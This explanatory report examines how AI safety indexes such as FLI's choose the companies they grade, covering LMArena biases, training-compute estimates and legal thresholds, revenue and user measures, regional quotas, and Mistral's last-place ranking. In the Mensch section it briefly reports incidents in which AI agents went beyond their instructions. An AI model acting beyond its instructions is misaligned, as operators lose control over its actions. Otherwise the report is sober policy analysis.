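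Another problem is that some models are compared far more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 percent of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. University of Michigan researchers found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that they could make a new model look too strong (*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, 2025). LMArena has since added a reweighting step intended to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly.

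Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it had retired without notice, 64 percent were open-weight or fully open-source. Old models are harder to rank accurately when they are no longer compared with new ones. This could affect FLI's view of Chinese developers and Mistral, which release many open-weight models, especially where it relies on historical rankings.

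Both sides have interests in this dispute. Several of the study's researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, including those whose models it ranks.

Even LMArena's figure of 11 points could move a company across FLI's cut-off. Adding it to Llama 4 Maverick's rating in the sample above would lift Meta from third to first of the four companies. It would make no difference to a company far above the cut-off. Amazon has never been on FLI's roster, even though Singh and colleagues name it among the main beneficiaries of private testing.

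### Other measures of capability

FLI could reduce its dependence on Arena by comparing it with another measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Both combine results from a range of benchmarks instead of asking visitors which answer they prefer, so a pleasant style is less of an advantage. But Chiang and colleagues built Arena partly because models may have been trained on a fixed benchmark's questions, and because such benchmarks miss much of what people ask for in practice.

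The leading companies would probably stay on the roster whichever measure FLI used. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported a change at the top of the Artificial Analysis index involving Anthropic and Google, which had both qualified through Arena a year earlier. Changes to the roster are more likely around tenth place, where Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai compete with developers outside the roster such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Xiaomi, which makes MiMo. FLI does not report checking its selection against either index, so its account does not show which of these companies would enter or drop out.

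If FLI switched to another index, it would still have to define "top ten" by picking a date, deciding whether to count models or companies, and saying what happens when scores are too close to separate. It would also need to check that its sources are independent. For example, Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page republishes Arena's own coding ratings, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation. A more useful check would be to publish the companies just below the cutoff on both a vote-based ranking and a benchmark-based one, with the reason for leaving each out.

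## Choosing companies by compute, revenue or number of users

Leaderboards such as Arena depend on voters' tastes and on which models companies submit. A publisher can avoid relying on either by choosing companies by size, measured by compute, revenue or number of users. Each measure gives a different reason for rating a company, and some are easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Measure | What it stands for | Who can check it |
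|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The resources behind a model and, roughly, its capability | The developer; outsiders usually have to estimate it |
| Revenue | The company's ability to pay for safety work | Anyone, if the company publishes accounts |
| Market share | Influence over customers and competitors | Competition authorities and research firms, once they have defined the market |
| Weekly users | How many people the company's products affect directly | The company |
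| Downloads of open-weight models | How far a model has spread beyond its developer's control | Anyone, on sites that display download counts |

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More computation generally produces a more capable model, and few companies have the hardware for the largest training runs. A common estimate for language models is:

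training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts, and the estimate counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion of them, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

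6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that amount, and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law. DeepSeek later built its R1 reasoning model on V3, but R1 would have reached the EU threshold only if the extra training had used about twice as much compute as V3's original run.

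Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. If that is right, a rule based on the EU's threshold would have included Mistral in 2025 and excluded DeepSeek. FLI included DeepSeek and excluded Mistral in both of its 2025 editions.

Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, shows which companies an index would have rated if it had used that threshold. The list has 33 models from 12 developers. Six of those developers are among the eight companies that FLI rated in December 2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing. The other six are Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and NVIDIA. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a successor would have needed only about 27 percent more compute to pass the threshold.

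### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch labels its estimate of Mistral Large 2's training compute "low-precision". The estimate combines the model's benchmark scores, details of the computers Mistral used, and what is known about Mistral's previous large model. Epoch used the cost of training the previous model and a cloud provider's prices to estimate that model's compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

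When a developer discloses too little, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested this method by hiding models' known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

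If the estimate for Mistral Large 2 were too high by that much, the true figure would be about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's line. Epoch had other evidence about Mistral, so its estimate may be more accurate than this comparison suggests. But errors of this size can change which companies an index rates. In the test, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's line and nearly double the true figure, which was below it.

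A roster built from these estimates would also depend partly on the leaderboards it was meant to replace, because Epoch used Arena and other rankings to find candidates from lesser-known developers. When Epoch infers compute from test scores, the estimate measures capability, expressed in FLOP.

Few companies publish the figures that could settle the matter. OpenAI left GPT-4's training compute out of its technical report, as Stanford CRFM noted in 2023. Wan and colleagues found that training compute was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Mistral scored zero on the 34 indicators about how companies build their models, nine of which concern compute. AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 flagship but gave no figure a year later.

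Outsiders can still find some of the information needed to estimate the training compute of Mistral Large 3, from December 2025. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the model's description page, gives 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion. Using the total by mistake would inflate the compute estimate about sixteenfold. The number of training tokens is harder to find, and the European Open Source AI Index records no information on the model's pretraining data. Mistral would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

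The hardware offers another route:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Mistral used 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If they ran at 40 percent of that speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have taken a little over three months, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would have taken more than two and a half years. The model is therefore very unlikely to have crossed California's threshold, but whether it crossed the EU's depends on how long the training run lasted. The database *Compute-intensive models* similarly estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, based on a cluster of 100,000 chips and the length of training.

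### When less compute does not mean less capability

Even an exact compute figure can mislead if a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The new model benefits from the computation used to train the older one, but the figure includes only the new model's own training. A company could therefore use another developer's model to build a capable one and stay below a compute threshold.

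Epoch quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model. The FMTI asks companies to name the models from which they derived their own. This would help a publisher identify models derived from larger ones, but it relies on companies to answer candidly.

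Efficient training methods cause a similar problem. FLI gave them as one of its reasons for adding DeepSeek, but under a compute rule they would count against including it. Reasoning models are also difficult because they do extra computation while answering. Epoch could not use its benchmark method on OpenAI's o1 because a high score might reflect this extra computation as well as the training.

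### Legal thresholds as ready-made rules

A publisher that adopts a legal threshold does not have to invent its own and cannot easily move it to suit a particular company. The EU's threshold uses compute alone. California's SB 53 sets two thresholds, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

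Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the same two thresholds in New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on January 1, 2027. The compute threshold is older than all three laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023.

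The table applies the thresholds to the companies on FLI's July 2026 roster. The estimates come from Epoch, except the one for DeepSeek. Most are for models from 2025 or earlier, so the judgements for 2026 are inferences.

| Company | Model and estimated compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25 line? | A "large frontier developer" in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably; its revenue counts together with SpaceX's |
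| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably; no estimate for later models |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably; no estimate for later models |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Passes on revenue; compute of newer models unknown |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 | Probably | Unknown |
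| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably | Unlikely |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen-2.5 72B: 7.9 × 10^24 | Unknown for newer models | Passes on revenue; compute of newer models unknown |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.3 × 10^24 | Not with V3; unknown for V4 | Not with V3; unknown for V4 |

The EU's threshold would keep most of FLI's roster but could also add companies such as ByteDance and NVIDIA. The states' thresholds would give a much shorter list of perhaps four or five companies, all American. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state laws nevertheless cover any developer, American or foreign, whose models people in those states can use.

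A fixed compute threshold also selects more companies as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring report that a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An index that kept the same threshold would eventually have to rate many more developers or add another criterion. California's law addresses this by requiring a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

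It is also unclear how to count compute for developers that build on other companies' models. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Illinois total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Opponents of the bill, quoted in WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, argued that a small company adapting a large open model could therefore fall within the definition. An index would have to decide whether to count the original model's compute toward such a company's total. If it did, it could end up rating many companies that have never carried out a large training run.

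Compute suits legislation because a developer can calculate in advance roughly how much a planned training run will take, and so know its legal duties before it starts. SB 53 lists such early determination among the aims for any revised definition. An index publisher gains little from this because it chooses companies after they have built their models, and it still has to estimate figures that a regulator could demand.

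SB 53 also aims for definitions that people outside the company can verify. The state laws may help with this. Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state that gives their identity and the names under which they do business. If Illinois makes these statements public, a publisher could take its roster from them and leave the estimating to the companies.

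California's definition could also cover companies that FLI's deployment requirement excludes. A company such as Safe Superintelligence would count as a frontier developer as soon as it began a large enough training run, even if it never released the model. But it would have to publish a framework only if its revenue also passed $500 million, and outsiders might not know that the run had begun.

### What revenue measures

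The revenue threshold exists mainly to spare smaller companies. SB 53 calls the developers it targets "well-resourced", and its opening findings mention the need to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. That makes sense for a law that requires frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports. Being rated is a much smaller burden, because a company can decline to answer FLI's survey.

For an index, the stronger argument for using revenue is that a rich company has no excuse for neglecting safety. But total revenue is a poor measure of a company's role in AI. Google and Meta would pass the $500 million threshold on advertising alone, and Alibaba on online shopping. Counting affiliates' revenue makes sense for judging what a group can afford, but less sense for judging how important its AI is, since SpaceX's income from rockets would help xAI qualify.

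Using only revenue from AI would be fairer but harder to check. Large companies often sell AI as part of a cloud or software package, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the revenue comes from AI, and a private company such as DeepSeek does not have to publish accounts as a listed company does. A company that gives away its model's weights may also have a lot of influence but earn little from the model.

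Critics of the Illinois bill also objected that a fixed $500 million revenue threshold will become less relevant as AI companies grow, WTTW News reported. According to SB 53's findings, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future. A publisher worried about severe risks would not want to exclude such a company because of its low revenue.

The cost of training is a more direct measure of what a company spends on AI. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would define a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations or had a compute cost above $100 million. Anthropic might have met neither condition in early 2025, although the Future of Life Institute, the FMTI team and SaferAI all rate it. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from that period, at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and a few tens of millions of dollars, and none of the company's earlier models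 on Epoch's list used more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Market share, users and downloads

Measures of reach, like number of users, indicate how many people a company's models affect, while compute and revenue indicate its resources. Reach matters most for everyday harms, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

Market share depends on the definition of the market. A company may lead in consumer subscriptions but have a small share of sales to businesses. In 2023 Britain's competition authority counted about 160 foundation models from more than 50 organisations, but reported that a few developers controlled most of the market. Stanford CRFM gave this concentration as the reason for rating only ten companies in the first FMTI. Concentration supports having a short list but does not determine which companies belong on it, and the researchers did not rank their candidates by market share.

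Weekly user counts favour companies with popular consumer products, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They understate the reach of companies that sell mainly to other businesses, which in Wan and colleagues' classification include Amazon, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Writer's model, the bank's customers are affected by the model but probably do not appear in any user count Writer publishes. Companies also decide what counts as a user, so someone who types one question into an assistant built into a messaging app could count the same as someone who relies on a chatbot every day.

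The FMTI asks companies how many people use each of their main products every month, and how usage divides between consumers and businesses. Wan and colleagues found that usage and training compute were among the subjects that companies disclosed least. A publisher ranking companies by number of users would therefore depend on figures that companies choose to announce, which often cover different periods and products.

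Downloads are much easier to check, but they favour developers of open-weight models such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so a rule based on downloads could not select it however many people used Claude. Downloads also don't measure use, because a hosting company might download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated testing system might download the same files a thousand times without anyone reading the output. Small models that run on a laptop may be downloaded more often than the flagship model that worries safety researchers.

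Downloads are more useful for finding companies that a publisher might otherwise miss. Epoch, for example, checked the most-downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face before estimating their compute. A high count can be a reason to look more closely at a developer, but it isn't enough to determine whether the developer should be rated.

### The FMTI's mixed test

The FMTI uses resource expenditure, capability and societal impact to identify flagship models, not to choose companies. In 2025, companies that submitted reports chose their flagships in consultation with the FMTI team. The guidance sets no minimum for any of the three considerations and gives no formula for combining them, so a costly model with few users and a cheaper one with many could both qualify.

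The main requirement for companies is that they develop "prominent" foundation models. The 2023 edition came closest to defining this, with a preference for developers of the most influential models, for variety among the companies, and for established firms that researchers could follow over time. Nine of its ten companies were also among the 16 named that year in three White House announcements on AI and in the announcement of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But influence was judged rather than measured, and Inflection made the list although outsiders could not yet directly access its flagship model.

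The 2025 edition still required companies to be prominent, and now also required them to have released a foundation model that year. Among the companies that did not submit reports, the team chose xAI and Anthropic because they were at the technical frontier, and Midjourney to represent image models. The team set no minimum for compute, revenue or users. A minimum at the EU's compute threshold could have excluded AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed using about a seventeenth of that amount.

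Considering several measures helps because a company that looks small on one may be important on another. DeepSeek used little computation for V3 but had wide influence, and a laboratory with enormous computing resources may have hardly any users. However, nobody outside the team can reproduce the selection from a vague term such as "prominent".

A publisher could set a threshold for each measure and rate every company that passes at least one. With thresholds for compute and downloads, for example, Mistral could have qualified in 2025 on the compute used for Mistral Large 2, and DeepSeek on downloads of its open-weight models. A company that hid its compute could still qualify on downloads or users. Requiring companies to pass every threshold, as the states do for large frontier developers, gives a shorter list, but if a company leaves one number undisclosed, the publisher may be unable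 to tell whether it qualifies.

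## Choosing companies by country or region

Choosing companies by size or capability can produce a list from very few countries. An index that used the thresholds in the American state laws, for example, would cover perhaps four or five companies, all from the United States. A publisher that wants a wider spread has to make location a separate criterion, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has done in three of its four editions.

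### Why include companies from several countries

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presents its index as an assessment of the world's leading AI companies, so it needs evidence from more than one country. In July 2026, FLI concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one" because one American, one Chinese and one European company had received failing grades, a conclusion it could not have drawn from American companies alone.

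A wider list that covers every major country may also protect the publisher from looking partisan. If FLI, which is based in the United States, rated only American companies, they could complain that it was holding them to a standard it didn't apply to their foreign competitors. Suspicion about national motives is common in this field. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged leading developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) quotes the reply of the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, that he could "clearly see their self-interest".

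Another reason to rate companies from several countries is to put equal pressure on rivals. A company's precautions often depend on what its competitors do. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own, and some cite competitors as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI say they would support a slowdown, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. An American company's willingness to take precautions therefore depends partly on what it believes about Chinese companies, and an index that grades both gives it some evidence. The pressure may still be unequal, since a bad grade from an American nonprofit probably matters less to a company whose customers and regulators are mostly in China.

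The main argument against reserving places for particular regions is that it selects companies for reasons unrelated to risk. A reserved place goes to the best candidate in the region, even if its models are well behind the frontier and less able to help with a serious cyberattack. Researchers could instead use the time to rate a more capable company from a country already on the list.

A company's location also doesn't show whom its models affect. Loeve and colleagues report that Europe relies heavily on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so Europeans may learn more about the risks they face from the grades of American companies than from the grade of a French one.

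FLI can reply that requiring at least one company per continent does little harm, because its list has no fixed length and a company added for its location doesn't push out a more capable one. The main drawback is that readers who see nine companies in one table will tend to assume that all nine were chosen for the same reason.

### Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud

The first Chinese company on the list was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the full report on the first edition, says that FLI selected companies by their expected ability to build the most powerful models by 2025. Zhipu is the only company for which it gives another reason, that FLI wanted the index to be "representative of leading companies globally".

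Outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu qualified on capability alone or whether representation made up for a weaker case, because FLI published no forecast of who would build the most powerful models. FLI also did not explain why it picked Zhipu over Alibaba or DeepSeek. Unlike those two, all six companies in the first edition had signed the Seoul commitments, but FLI did not describe signing as a requirement.

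Although Zhipu was included partly for its location, it came fourth with 1.11 points, ahead of xAI with 0.75 and Meta with 0.65. It was also one of only two companies to engage with the survey's questions.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute repeated the argument about global representation for both Zhipu and DeepSeek, which was new to its index. It also gave two reasons for DeepSeek alone. One was efficient training, a technical achievement that belongs with capability. The other was growing influence in the Chinese AI industry, which is closer to representation because it explains why DeepSeek would be a good example of that industry.

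The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 because it had a model in the top ten on LMArena, and gave no regional reason. DeepSeek and Z.ai qualified through the same leaderboard, so capability was the basis for including all three Chinese companies in that edition. This gives some support to FLI's decision to include Z.ai a year earlier, though it does not show that the company would have passed the same test in 2024.

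| Company | First edition | Reason of capability | Reason of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | December 2024 | Expected, like the other five, to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025 | Makes the index representative of leading companies globally |
| DeepSeek | July 2025 | Performance of its flagship model; efficient training | Global representation; growing influence in China |
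| Alibaba Cloud | December 2025 | A model in LMArena's top ten | None stated |
| Mistral | July 2026 | None stated for Mistral in particular | At least one company from Europe |

### Grading companies under different laws

When an index covers companies from several countries, its criteria may suit some of them better than others. Zhipu and DeepSeek both received an F in July 2025, but FLI cautioned that its index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China also already had regulations for advanced AI, so its companies had less need for voluntary rules.

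FLI tried to correct for this in December 2025 by giving reviewers a short account of the Chinese laws, technical standards and official guidance relevant to each domain, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and British expectations. Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also joined the panel for that edition. Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02. The reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

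The extra context may have helped, but Z.ai had also disclosed more about how it assesses risks, DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about them, and FLI had replaced some of its indicators. In July 2026 FLI kept the account of Chinese regulation and Zeng stayed on the panel, yet Z.ai fell to 0.88 and DeepSeek fell to 0.47, losing most of what it had gained. If reviewers' ignorance of Chinese law had been the main cause of the low grades in 2025, the improvement should have lasted.

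Whether a company deserves credit for obeying the law is also a question of principle. Whether it took a precaution voluntarily matters to readers who want to know how it would behave in a country with weaker rules, or if the rules changed, but not to readers who only want to know how dangerous its models are. FLI leaves the question to its reviewers, who may disagree.

### How Mistral got its place

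Mistral was missing from the first three editions of FLI's index, and FLI did not say why when it described how it chose companies. The December 2025 rule explains its absence from that edition if no Mistral model was in LMArena's top ten. Its absence from the earlier editions is harder to explain, because FLI already wanted the index to represent leading companies globally but applied this aim only to Chinese companies.

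In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added a rule that its index must include at least one company from each of "the three leading AI continents", which it lists as North America, Europe and Asia. The index already included Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from Asia, and at least Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from North America, so the rule could have made a difference only for Europe.

FLI does not say that it included Mistral under this rule, but it very likely did. The rule and the company appeared in the same edition. FLI cites no Arena result for Mistral, and the company's newer model joined the leaderboard only after FLI had finished collecting evidence. Loeve and colleagues describe Mistral as the region's best hope for developing a frontier model of its own, which implies that the region did not yet have one. The archived April leaderboard would show whether Mistral was in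 the top ten.

Continents are a crude basis for choosing companies. The three Chinese companies already represent Asia, so the rule does not add one from Japan, South Korea or India, although those countries regulate AI very differently from China. FLI says it plans to cover more regions as the frontier changes.

Mistral came last of the nine companies with 0.33 points. It received an F in five domains and a D- in Information Sharing. DeepSeek, just above it with 0.47, received the same grades except for a D- in Current Harms. FLI told Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks and engage seriously with existential safety, which its leaders "consistently" downplayed.

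While preparing the 2024 edition, FLI considered adding a third of a point to the scores of companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, reasoning that large companies at the frontier should meet the highest standards. It dropped the idea for simplicity, and the adjustment would not have changed that year's ranking. In July 2026, the same adjustment would have raised Mistral's score to 0.66, just above xAI's 0.65. If DeepSeek had also received it, its score would have been 0.80 and xAI would have ranked last.

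The News International's *Mistral AI new model beats Chinese competitors in cybersecurity, claims CEO* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, said in Abu Dhabi that the company's newest model was better than Chinese models in some respects, including cybersecurity. He did not name the models or the measure. If he is right, Mistral could qualify for the next edition through the leaderboard and would not need a regional place. Skill in cybersecurity would also answer the complaint that Mistral's place has nothing to do with risk, because a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can help attackers as well as defenders.

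### Mistral's objection

Mistral told the news agency AFP that FLI's framework does not suit its way of developing models. According to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a French version of the AFP report, Mistral argued that FLI had designed its criteria for closed models and that the ranking penalises open-weight ones. A company that downloads an open-weight model decides how to adjust and deploy it and can build the safety controls that its own situation requires. On this view, the developer is the wrong company to assess for those controls.

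Some of FLI's indicators fit this complaint. One covers whether a developer publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a deployed model, but people who run their own copy of the model can write a different prompt. Another covers whether a developer stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard to guarantee once users have the weights.

FLI's reviewers have also objected to open weights as such. In 2024 they criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its frontier models, because malicious users could easily remove the safeguards. A year later FLI advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. A company that releases weights as part of its business will lose points for doing so, whatever else it does.

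But the objection explains only part of Mistral's result. The company also received an F for Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability. A developer can publish a framework or protect whistleblowers regardless of how it releases its models. Testing before release is arguably more important for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it afterwards. Criminals can also download a Mistral model, and they will not add the careful controls that a bank may well build around it.

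DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which Boursorama notes also release many open-weight models, all finished above Mistral. FLI's table ranks Z.ai fifth, Alibaba Cloud sixth and DeepSeek eighth. The AFP report published by NDTV apparently swaps two of them, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Mistral is not purely an open-weight developer, since Stanford's 2025 transparency index classed it as closed based on its flagship model.

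Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and FLI's president, told AFP that he was "very disappointed" to see Mistral come last, because Europe has been a leader in AI safety and he had expected the company to do more. He added that FLI had contacted Mistral many times but that it had not answered the survey. Five of the nine companies did.

Tegmark's reply is a fair criticism of Mistral's transparency, but it does not show whether the criteria suit open-weight models. Mistral could have used the survey to explain to reviewers how responsibility for safety is divided between the company and its customers. Mistral also said that it complies with the EU's AI Act. That could be true even with a score of 0.33, because the index covers matters outside the Act, such as support for external safety research, and companies can give the EU's AI Office documents they do not publish.

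### Mensch on the safety debate

Mensch disagrees with FLI about which risks are serious. In February 2026, before FLI stopped collecting evidence, the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ quoted him as calling warnings of catastrophe mainly a distraction and the extreme risks science fiction (*Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε*, 2026). He thought the real danger was that AI controlled by a few American companies would influence how people think and vote.

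Mensch and Mistral returned to the subject after the ranking. In September, Mistral accused some established companies of pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over competitors", in a statement quoted by Loeve and colleagues. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports an October interview in which Mensch said the main risk was that two or three companies would control the technology. He blamed poor design and supervision for recent incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. He argued that AI is still software and that its operators can switch it off.

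These opinions affect Mistral's grade. One indicator in the FLI Index covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Another covers whether the company has endorsed FLI's own October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. A company that sincerely rejects FLI's view of the danger will do badly on both. Meanwhile, FLI acknowledges that its Current Harms domain does not capture the concentration of power, the risk that worries Mensch most.

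Mistral's grade may therefore partly reflect how far it agrees with FLI, but Mensch's arguments do not show that the company needs fewer precautions. If poor design and supervision caused the recent incidents, companies have more reason to test and monitor their models, which is much of what the index covers. Mistral also cannot switch off copies of its open-weight models that other people run. Mensch may be right that large companies gain commercially from stressing the dangers, but Mistral competes with those companies and would gain from lighter rules.

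### Where Google DeepMind belongs

FLI's rule for continents depends on each company clearly belonging to one. In July 2025 FLI wrote that its five non-Chinese companies were based in the United States and the United Kingdom. It did not say which was British, but it almost certainly meant Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, because the other four (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) are American.

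Google DeepMind is based in Britain, which is in Europe but not in the European Union. If it counts as a European company, the index included a European company from the first edition, and the July 2026 rule did not require FLI to add Mistral or any other company.

FLI seems to have changed how it groups countries, or at least its wording. In December 2025 it still contrasted China with "US and UK contexts", but in a very similar passage in July 2026 it referred to the US and Europe. The July report also calls Mistral the top European AI company. Google DeepMind is a far larger developer and scored 2.01 to Mistral's 0.33, so by then FLI must have been treating Google DeepMind as American or using "European" to mean the EU.

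Either choice is defensible, because the parent company is American but the laboratory that FLI names in its table has its headquarters in London. A publisher could settle this by stating whether it locates a company by the headquarters of the organisation it rates or of the ultimate parent. The same question would arise if an American group bought Mistral.

Whether Google DeepMind counts as European affects one of FLI's main findings. Under the heading "European dissonance", the July 2026 report contrasts the EU's leadership in regulation with the last-place ranking of Europe's top company. If Google DeepMind were included, Europe would have had the third-best company as well as the worst, and the contrast would be much weaker. Even if it is excluded, the finding depends on a single company and cannot show how European developers in general behave.

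FLI could avoid the difficulty by requiring a company from the EU instead of from Europe. Google DeepMind would then clearly not count, and the contrast with EU regulation would make more sense. But the AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so a French headquarters does not put Mistral under a different AI law from theirs. Mistral does add evidence about a company that developed in the EU, with European governments among its supporters. Whether that justifies a reserved place depends on whether FLI wants to compare developers or the political systems around them.

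The panel has no such rule. In July 2026 its seven reviewers worked in the United States, Canada, Britain and China, and none was at an EU institution. FLI cites geographic diversity as a strength of the panel, and it had explained Chinese regulation to reviewers who might not know it, although absolute standards should make a reviewer's location irrelevant.

### Other ways to cover several countries

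The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) covers the same three continents without reserving a place for each. Nine of its 13 companies are American, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, AI21 Labs is Israeli and Mistral is French. The FMTI team has treated variety as one of several aims, and Mistral can qualify as a prominent developer without ranking high on Arena. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell how much weight the team gave to variety, whereas anyone can check whether FLI's list is missing a continent.

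SaferAI's framework ratings cover twelve companies that signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, regardless of where they are based. They include Cohere from Canada, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Naver from South Korea, countries that FLI's continental rule misses. None of the twelve is Chinese, despite China's importance, and the only one that could count as European is again Google DeepMind.

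A publisher can also limit its comparison to one country. Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, reports on AI safety in China. Chinese developers all work under the same national laws, so if one publishes its safety tests and another does not, regulation cannot explain the difference, whereas it might explain a gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic. Researchers who know the language and the regulators are also less likely to overlook evidence. But a comparison within China cannot show whether the best Chinese company is more careful than an average American one, which a government negotiating over a joint slowdown would want to know.

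## Companies that do not answer, and companies never considered

FLI graded Mistral in July 2026 even though the company had not answered its survey. Under the FMTI team's 2024 procedure, Mistral could have avoided a score by declining to take part. Publishers who let companies opt out cover a different set of companies from those who rate everyone, and often have different evidence about the same company.

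### Scoring only the companies that agree

For the 2023 FMTI, researchers gathered public information on ten companies, so no company could opt out. For the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues asked the leaders of 19 companies to submit reports covering all 100 indicators. Fourteen agreed. The other five (01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI) received no score, though Cohere and Inflection had been in the 2023 edition.

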